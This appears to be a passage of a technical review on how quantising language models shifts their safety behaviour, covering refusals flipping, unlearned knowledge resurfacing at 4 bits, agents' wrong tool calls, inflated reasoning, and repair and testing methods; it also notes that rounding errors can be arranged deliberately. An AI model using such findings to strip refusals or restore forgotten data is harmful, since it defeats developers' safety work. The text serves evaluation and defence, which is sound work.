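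To show that quantisation undoes safety training, a study would have to compare the quantised model with the model from before that training. If quantisation does undo it, the quantised model's changed answers should match the earlier model's answers more often than chance would predict. Rath and Maliakkal, Hua and colleagues, and Ferrara tested only models that had already been through safety training.

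### What rounding does to a small update

Several papers propose that rounding could undo late training because such training often changes each weight only slightly. If the old and new weights round to the same grid value, the change is lost in the quantised model. *QUAIL* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) both use this argument to explain why unlearning fails after quantisation.

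The argument is correct for most individual weights but not for their average. Suppose training raises a weight by δ, which is smaller than the step *s*. The stored value changes only if a rounding boundary, midway between two grid values, lies between the old weight and the new one. If the old weights are spread evenly over a step, this happens with probability δ/*s*, and the stored value then moves by a whole step:

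average stored change = (δ/*s*) × *s* = δ

variance of the stored change = δ(*s* − δ)

If the update is 1% of a step, 99 weights in 100 keep their old stored value and one moves by a full step. The average change is still 1% of a step, but the standard deviation of the changes is about 10%, ten times the update itself. Rounding therefore preserves the update on average but replaces its detail with noise. The varied positions of the original weights have the same effect as the noise added in dithering.

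Whether the trained behaviour survives depends on how many weights contribute to it. Suppose 4,096 weights with inputs of equal size all push one output the same way, each by 1% of a step. The total push is 41 steps and the noise about 6, so most of the effect survives. If each update is only 0.01% of a step, the push is 0.4 steps and the noise 0.6, and the effect on that output is lost.

*DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to everything a model learns after its initial training. It argues that rounding noise disproportionately damages these small changes, and it chooses quantised values that preserve the direction of each change from the base model. When an update is 1% of a rounding step, ordinary rounding leaves the stored weight on the correct side of the base weight only 51% of the time, even though the average change is right. In a pilot with an 8-bit format, the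 method recovered a trained writing style that standard quantisation had lost. The pilot tested style and general performance, so it provides little evidence about refusals.

### The return of unlearned knowledge

Unlearning research makes the comparison missing from the social-bias studies, because it also tests the model from before the late training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a model trained on BBC News articles and made it forget some of them. They used gradient ascent, which makes the text to be forgotten less likely, and negative preference optimisation, which treats that text as a bad answer. To protect the model's other knowledge, they combined each method with either further training on the articles to be kept or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on them.

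The table gives scores for questions about the forgotten articles, where a higher score means that the model remembers more.

| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Gradient ascent, further training | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent, prediction penalty | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 |
| Negative preference, further training | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
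| Negative preference, prediction penalty | 36.6 | 37.2 | 53.7 |
| Retrained without the articles | 33.1 | – | 36.0 |

At 4 bits, all four unlearned models scored almost as high as the original model at the same precision. The retrained model's score barely changed, so quantisation had not supplied knowledge that the model never had. All four combinations also failed on a second model, which was supposed to forget the Harry Potter novels. Across both datasets, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantisation and 83% at 4 bits. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as plain rounding, so the direction of the shift there did not depend on the particular rounding error.

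Zhang and colleagues are right that unlearning updates are small. Developers keep the learning rate low to protect the model's other abilities, so the 4-bit builds made before and after unlearning store nearly the same values. An 8-bit step is about one-eighteenth as large as a 4-bit step, so the same update is much larger relative to the noise. Zhang and colleagues also say that a weight must change by more than a full step to alter the build, but the derivation above shows that a tiny change is enough when the weight is close to a rounding boundary.

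The two builds should behave alike because they are nearly identical, but that doesn't explain why both remember the articles rather than forget them. When the rounding error is much larger than the update, each build is about equally far from the model that remembers and the model that has forgotten. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* that unlearning finds only a narrow region of weights in which the model forgets, so a small move in most directions leaves that region. When they moved an unlearned model's weights in two random directions, the loss on the forgotten articles changed much faster than the loss on the articles to be kept.

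If this is right, the curvature term dominates, and flipping the sign of every rounding error would restore the knowledge just as well. Adding random errors of the same size to an unlearned 16-bit model would test this explanation directly, because the unlearning update would stay intact on every weight.

Later methods try to make unlearning survive quantisation. Wang and colleagues simulate the rounding of the most sensitive weights during unlearning. With gradient ascent and further training, this lowered the 4-bit score from 50.1 to 28.3, about the same as the score before quantisation. Zhang and colleagues' method, which makes larger changes to fewer parts of the network, reached 34.6. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) also concentrates the changes in a few layers, so that more of the changes are large enough to cross a rounding boundary.

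Refusals don't respond to 4-bit rounding the way unlearned knowledge does. If rounding generally removed late training, most 4-bit builds would refuse far fewer harmful requests, and the audits did not find that. Refusal training may change the weights more than unlearning does, or refusals may hold across a wider region of weights.

### The claim of "numerical truncation" under NF4

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, say that "numerical truncation" suppresses the model's safety vector. In their example, the original model refuses a harmful request and its NF4 build complies. But NF4 rounds each weight to the nearest level, so it has no truncation that could push the weights one way. The example shows that rounding can still reverse a refusal, but one reply is not enough to tell whether refusals shift in a general direction.

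The wider experiment by Li and colleagues doesn't establish the mechanism either. They compared the replies of six chat models before and after quantisation and measured how uncertain each model was about its first token, but neither measurement shows whether the model's activations moved along a refusal direction. Some replies changed from compliance to refusal and others from refusal to compliance, and in most of the models the first change appears to have been at least as common as the second. A keyword detector labelled any reply containing a word such as "illegal" or "harmful" as a refusal, so it would have mislabelled a compliant answer whose warning included such a word.

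### Wrong tool calls by agents

An agent is a model that acts by calling tools, which are functions in other software. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that help a simulated customer with telephone problems and counted how often each agent called a tool that wasn't on its list.

| Model | Wrong calls, 16-bit | Wrong calls, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 19.5% | 38.3% |
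| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.61% | 0.43% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 0.38% | 0.47% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.26% | 1.21% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 0.04% | 0.26% |

The share rose in five of the six models, but the increase was statistically significant only in Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.5-27B. No change was significant in four further tests with retail customers, where the typical error was a wrong customer or order number. Eight-bit weights did not significantly increase either kind of error.

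The 4-bit Gemma-4-31B made almost no new kinds of error. Of its 1,646 wrong calls, only three were to a tool that the original had never wrongly called. Nearly all the others were to real tools that only the customer could use, such as the airplane mode switch on the customer's phone.

Jang and colleagues attribute this to symmetric noise acting on close decisions, where the most likely wrong choice is one the model already makes sometimes. This explains why the errors are familiar, but probably not why they doubled. If the margins follow a bell curve, the noise would need a standard deviation 2.7 times theirs to raise the rate from 19.5% to 38.3%. Shifting every margin toward the wrong choice by a little over half a standard deviation would have the same effect. The rate also rose by about 17 to 18 points whether a task had started with few wrong calls or many, whereas noise should have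 had the least effect on tasks where the rate was already near 50%. Neither calculation allows for the possibility that one wrong call makes the next more likely.

The agents' final scores barely reflected the change. Gemma-4-31B solved 66.7% of tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits. The gap was small because the test allowed ten failed calls per conversation, which usually gave the agent time to recover. When only conversations with at most two failed calls counted as successes, the gap widened to 16.7 points. The errors were also easy to prevent. When the program reminded the agent after each failed call which tools it had, the 4-bit share fell to 2.9%.

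### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer, but They Do Not*, Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, science and programming. They made 14 coarsely quantised versions, using either 3 bits for weights alone or 4 bits for weights, activations and cache. Twelve of these wrote more than their originals on average across the tests. The other two, both made from a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote slightly less. Milder quantisation changed the length little.

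The largest increase came from a 3-bit AWQ build of the smallest model. On one set of maths problems, its average reasoning grew from 5,200 to 23,400 tokens while its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. It found the right answer and then abandoned it on 139 of 500 problems, up from 19, and these cases made up just over half of its errors.

To find the cause, Lotfi and colleagues gave the original and the build the same text and compared their predictions for each next token. The predictions differed most where the original was uncertain. At those points, words such as "Wait" and "But" were two to four times as likely to be among the top 20 candidates as elsewhere. Noise that favours no particular word can therefore make the reasoning longer, because it has the most influence where the alternatives more often include words that start another round of checking.

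Directly changing the probability of these words confirmed that they affect the length of reasoning. Making 50 of them less likely shortened the smallest model's reasoning by 12% to 23% on average and left its accuracy the same or slightly better. Making them more likely lengthened its reasoning by up to 445%. Making the words less likely also shortened the unquantised models' reasoning by 6% to 10%, so the words were already adding length before quantisation strengthened the effect.

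## Can a shift be foreseen or reduced before a quantised model is released?

None of the predictors tested so far can replace counting refusals in the finished build. Several quantisation methods have improved models' scores on safety tests, but their developers did not check whether the models also refused more harmless requests. The most dependable option is to compare each build with its original and measure how much the answers change for reasons other than quantisation.

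### Text quality and internal measurements

Text quality did not predict safety consistently across the six models Kadadekar studied, although it would be the most convenient predictor because most developers already check it. Kadadekar examined 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, builds with better text were safer in some models and less safe in others. For BERTScore and refusals, the models split evenly, with three in each direction. Each model contributed fewer than ten builds, so the direction of some of these correlations is probably due to chance. A quality check does catch builds that fail at everything, such as the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Perplexity can also miss safety changes, since an ordinary check would probably pass Kaya's half-size copy of Llama-3.2-3B even though its response to jailbreaks changed.

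Kadadekar also tested four internal measurements on AWQ and GPTQ builds. The orientation of the refusal direction and the rounding error in neurons linked to safety looked much the same in builds that kept their refusals and builds that lost them. Changes in the model's confidence and in its uncertainty about its first token did not separate the dangerous builds from the others either.

The direction of a shift can't be predicted from the size of each neuron's rounding error. Reversing the sign of a rounding error leaves its size the same in every neuron, yet the original and reversed errors shifted Kaya's models in opposite directions.

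### The Refusal Template Stability Index

A chat model tends to open its refusals with the same few words. Kadadekar noticed that when builds lost refusals, the remaining ones were longer and had more varied openings. The Refusal Template Stability Index scores this pattern using four features of a model's refusals, shown here for the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B.

| Feature | Change from the original |
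|---|---|
| Share of refusals with the most common opening | −0.335 |
| Number of different openings per refusal | +0.405 |
| Entropy of the openings (higher when they are more evenly spread) | +0.319 |
| Average length of a refusal | +67.9 tokens |

The index ignores the sign of each change and rescales its size, so that the smallest change among the 45 quantised builds counts as 0 and the largest as 1. It then adds the four results:

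index = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + *w*₃φ₃ + *w*₄φ₄

Each φ is the rescaled change in one feature, and its weight *w* is proportional to how strongly that feature correlates with the loss of refusals. Kadadekar reports three of these correlations, and the strongest is −0.78, for the number of different openings. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk and a score of 0.40 or more as high risk. The build in the table scored 0.43, so it counts as high risk.

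The index put 23 of the 45 builds in the low-risk group. All ten dangerous builds scored higher and would have gone on to a direct safety test. Nine of the ten kept a steady text quality but lost a large share of their refusals, and the other was a Q2_K build of Mistral-7B that narrowly missed the quality limit.

This result is weak evidence about new models, because the same 45 builds were used to set the rescaling, weights and cutoffs and to test them. Kadadekar recalculated the weights and rescaling 45 times, leaving out one build each time, and still caught all ten dangerous builds. But the features and cutoffs stayed fixed, and other builds of the same model usually remained in the data. Six of the ten dangerous builds came from two models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. Leaving out one whole model at a time would be a harder test. Even if the ten cases were independent, the 95% interval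 for the true detection rate would extend down to 72%.

A much simpler rule, testing every AWQ and GPTQ build and every GGUF build below 4 bits, would have done almost as well on these data. It would also have caught all ten dangerous builds, and it would have cleared 22 builds instead of 23 without measuring anything. This rule was also chosen with hindsight, but its results show that catching all ten is weak evidence of a rule's value. The AWQ and GPTQ builds probably also ran in a different program from their baselines, which may itself have changed how their refusals began.

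The index saves little work, because a tester has to collect replies to harmful prompts to calculate it and could simply count the refusals in those replies. It is also unreliable when a model stops refusing. Kadadekar tried it on published replies from two unrelated models, one of which had refused none of 100 jailbreak prompts. With no refusals to measure, the program returned a score of 0, which falls in the low-risk band, but Kadadekar treated the case as having insufficient data.

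### Keeping the critical weights at 16 bits

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* proposes leaving the weights that matter most for safety unquantised. To find them, the method calculates how steeply the model's loss changes with each weight, once on harmful requests from AdvBench and once on ordinary instructions:

safety score = (average squared slope on AdvBench) − β × (average squared slope on ordinary instructions)

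β sets how strongly the second term counts, and the main tests used β = 1. The method adds a similar score for social bias, keeps the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and converts the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests from MultiJail.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
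| AWQ | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| AWQ with protected weights | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |

The protected build was far safer than the original in Korean and Arabic. Keeping more weights exact should bring a build closer to its original, so preservation does not easily explain a 50-point gain over it. The build may have become more cautious in general. The safety tests couldn't detect this, because they consisted of harmful requests and multiple-choice questions. A separate test with ordinary instructions found no loss of usefulness, but it did not target harmless requests that sound dangerous.

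The protection also takes up most of the space that quantisation saves. With 60% of the weights at 16 bits, the average is

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

An ordinary 8-bit build uses only about 8.5 bits per weight, and 8-bit builds usually shift little anyway. Protecting 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits. At that setting, the attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse, was 4.8%, compared with 6.1% for the original model and 6.0% for plain AWQ. But accuracy on SafetyBench fell to 73.8%, below plain AWQ's 75.9%.

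The choice of which weights to protect may matter less than the researchers assume. The selection rule from Q-resafe, an earlier repair method, gave a lower attack success rate than the method's own rule on Do-Not-Answer, but a higher one on a second set of harmful requests. Testing a build that protects randomly chosen weights would show whether the scoring helps at all. The researchers tested the method only with AWQ, on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

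### Adding safety to the quantiser's objective

Many quantisers choose their settings to keep a layer's output or the model's predictions close to the original's. Wee and colleagues changed this objective for a method that transforms weights and activations before rounding them. Their version also rewards the build for differing from the base model, the version that existed before the developers trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests:

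loss = KL(chat model, build) − 0.75 × KL(base model, build)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. The method needs only 128 samples of ordinary text and no safety data, but it also needs a copy of the base model.

With 4-bit weights and activations, the new objective raised Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score to 60.1%, compared with 57.5% for the best existing method and 62.6% for the original model. Perplexity was slightly worse, at 8.41 instead of 8.29. The gains were smaller for Llama-2-7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2-7B (0.3 points). Some of the Llama-3.1-8B gain may come from tuning, because Wee and colleagues compared settings by their SafetyBench scores on the same model. Nearby settings scored between 58.1% and 59.7%.

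This objective can favour a build that refuses more than the original. Suppose a reply can open only with "Sure" or with a refusal. The base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and the chat model 0.3. If the build gives it probability *q*, the loss is, apart from a constant,

0.15 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*)

This keeps falling as *q* drops below 0.3, so a build that never opens with "Sure" would get the best possible score, ahead of one that matches the chat model. In practice the build can't move that far, because the transformations affect only the rounding. Still, a test for over-refusal would be especially useful here, and the study did not include one. Its safety results come mostly from multiple-choice questions, with a check of AdvBench attacks on Qwen2-7B. Wee and colleagues did not test weight-only formats, the kind most people run at home.

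### Using quantisation to repair a model

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, used the quantisation step to restore refusals, which further training on a new task can weaken. They first fitted a linear boundary between activations on harmful and harmless requests in each layer of the original model, before the further training. They then adjusted the scaling and clipping of the retrained model's weights and activations. This keeps each layer's output on harmless requests close to its previous value and pushes activations on harmful requests further onto the harmful side of the boundary, where the original model would refuse.

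In one test of Q-realign, Llama-2-7B answered 40.4% of harmful requests after being retrained on data that included 5% harmful examples. Q-realign at 8 bits for weights and activations reduced the rate to 7.9%, and accuracy on general knowledge questions barely changed, from 48.0% to 47.2%. In a test with 10% harmful examples, using 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the rate fell from 44.2% to 13.6% and accuracy from 48.3% to 45.4%. At 4 bits for both, the rate fell to 2.9%, but only because the model's output had become less coherent.

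These results show that a quantiser can shift refusals substantially in a chosen direction, but not whether it can keep a healthy model's refusals where they were. Tan and colleagues measured harmful replies and task accuracy, neither of which would reveal over-refusal. For example, a harmless question about killing a computer process might fall on the harmful side of the boundary, and the model would then refuse it more often.

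*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes using projection to correct adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a quantised model. Projection keeps the part of a weight change that lies along chosen directions, here those associated with safe behaviour, and discards the rest. Tan and colleagues tested an earlier projection method, SafeLoRA, in their comparison. Averaged over five training sets, it lowered the rate of harmful replies from 37.3% to 30.5%, while Q-realign lowered it to 7.6%. SafeLoRA's models were not quantised, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of what projection could do for a quantised model. The comparison did not measure over-refusal either.

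### Changes caused by the software alone

An original model and its quantised build often differ in more than their weights when they are compared. They may run in different engines (the programs that run the model), and even the same engine can give different answers after a restart. It may also use a different batch size (the number of requests processed together) or a different kernel (the low-level routine for a particular calculation). *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* measured these effects separately on two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash with 9 billion parameters and Clef with 27 billion. Both choose one option from a fixed list instead of writing text. The table shows how many of 2,400 decisions each change altered.

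| What changed | Clef-flash | Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel | 10 | 14 |
| Quantisation to Q8_0 | 21 | 25 |
| Quantisation to FP8 | 51 | 39 |
| Quantisation to Q4_K_M | 139 | 84 |
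| Quantisation to NVFP4 | 139 | 136 |

Both 4-bit formats changed far more decisions than any software change did. Eight-bit quantisation was harder to distinguish from software noise, since Q8_0 changed about as many decisions as restarting an NVFP4 build did. A tester who compared an 8-bit build with its original only once could mistake this noise for an effect of quantisation.

One restart may not be enough to measure this noise. The researchers started Clef's NVFP4 build three times. The second and third runs differed from each other on 4 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22. Effects from different sources also don't simply add together. Clef-flash's FP8 build differed from the original on 51 decisions when both ran in vLLM, but on only 47 when the original ran in another engine.

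An overall score can hide most of the changes. On the full set of 31,275 questions, Clef's Q4_K_M build gave only six fewer correct answers than the original. But 436 answers changed from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

The study used two models from one family on one type of processor and did not test refusals. A chat model may be more sensitive to software changes, because a small difference at any token can alter the rest of the reply. Testers should therefore measure the noise on their own model and prompts.

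### A test of one build

In a sound test, the original and the quantised build receive the same prompts, as identical tokens, in the same engine. Both should take the most likely token at each step, so that random sampling doesn't add to the differences between their answers. If the two models run in different engines, the tester can run the original in both engines and see how much its answers differ.

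An 8-bit build of the same model is a useful comparison because its rounding errors are much smaller. If the 8-bit build shifts as much as the 4-bit build, the cause may be the chat format or the engine. The tester should also restart the engine and rerun the 4-bit build at least twice, with the batch size fixed, and record which kernels ran. The largest difference between any two runs gives a cautious estimate of the noise.

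The prompts should include blunt harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. The last group matters because quantisation can raise or lower over-refusal. Abbas and colleagues found that 4-bit quantisation raised the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and lowered it by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The average across all their models hardly changed (18.6% before and 19.1% after). In the 8-bit builds, the rate changed by at most 3.6 points, and no change was statistically significant.

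For each group of prompts, the tester counts how many outcomes changed in each direction. If the shift is small, its standard error is approximately

√(churn / number of prompts)

With 400 prompts and a churn of 18%, the standard error of the measured shift is 2.1 points, so the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of it. A measured shift of zero would be compatible with a real shift of up to about 4 points in either direction. Halving the interval takes four times as many prompts. The tester should decide beforehand how large a shift is acceptable, and pass the build only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

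A judge model can label most of the replies, but a person should check a sample. The sample should include prompts where the judge's labels did not change, since most of the shift in Kaya's human labels came from such cases. The tester should also check that the replies make sense, because a broken build can produce very few harmful replies. If a shift appears only after the tester has searched many groups of prompts, the tester should confirm it on new prompts.

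The test result applies only to the file tested, because another build with the same method and number of bits can contain different rounding errors. Someone can also arrange rounding errors deliberately, so an average error of zero does not guarantee that a copy from an unknown source is safe.
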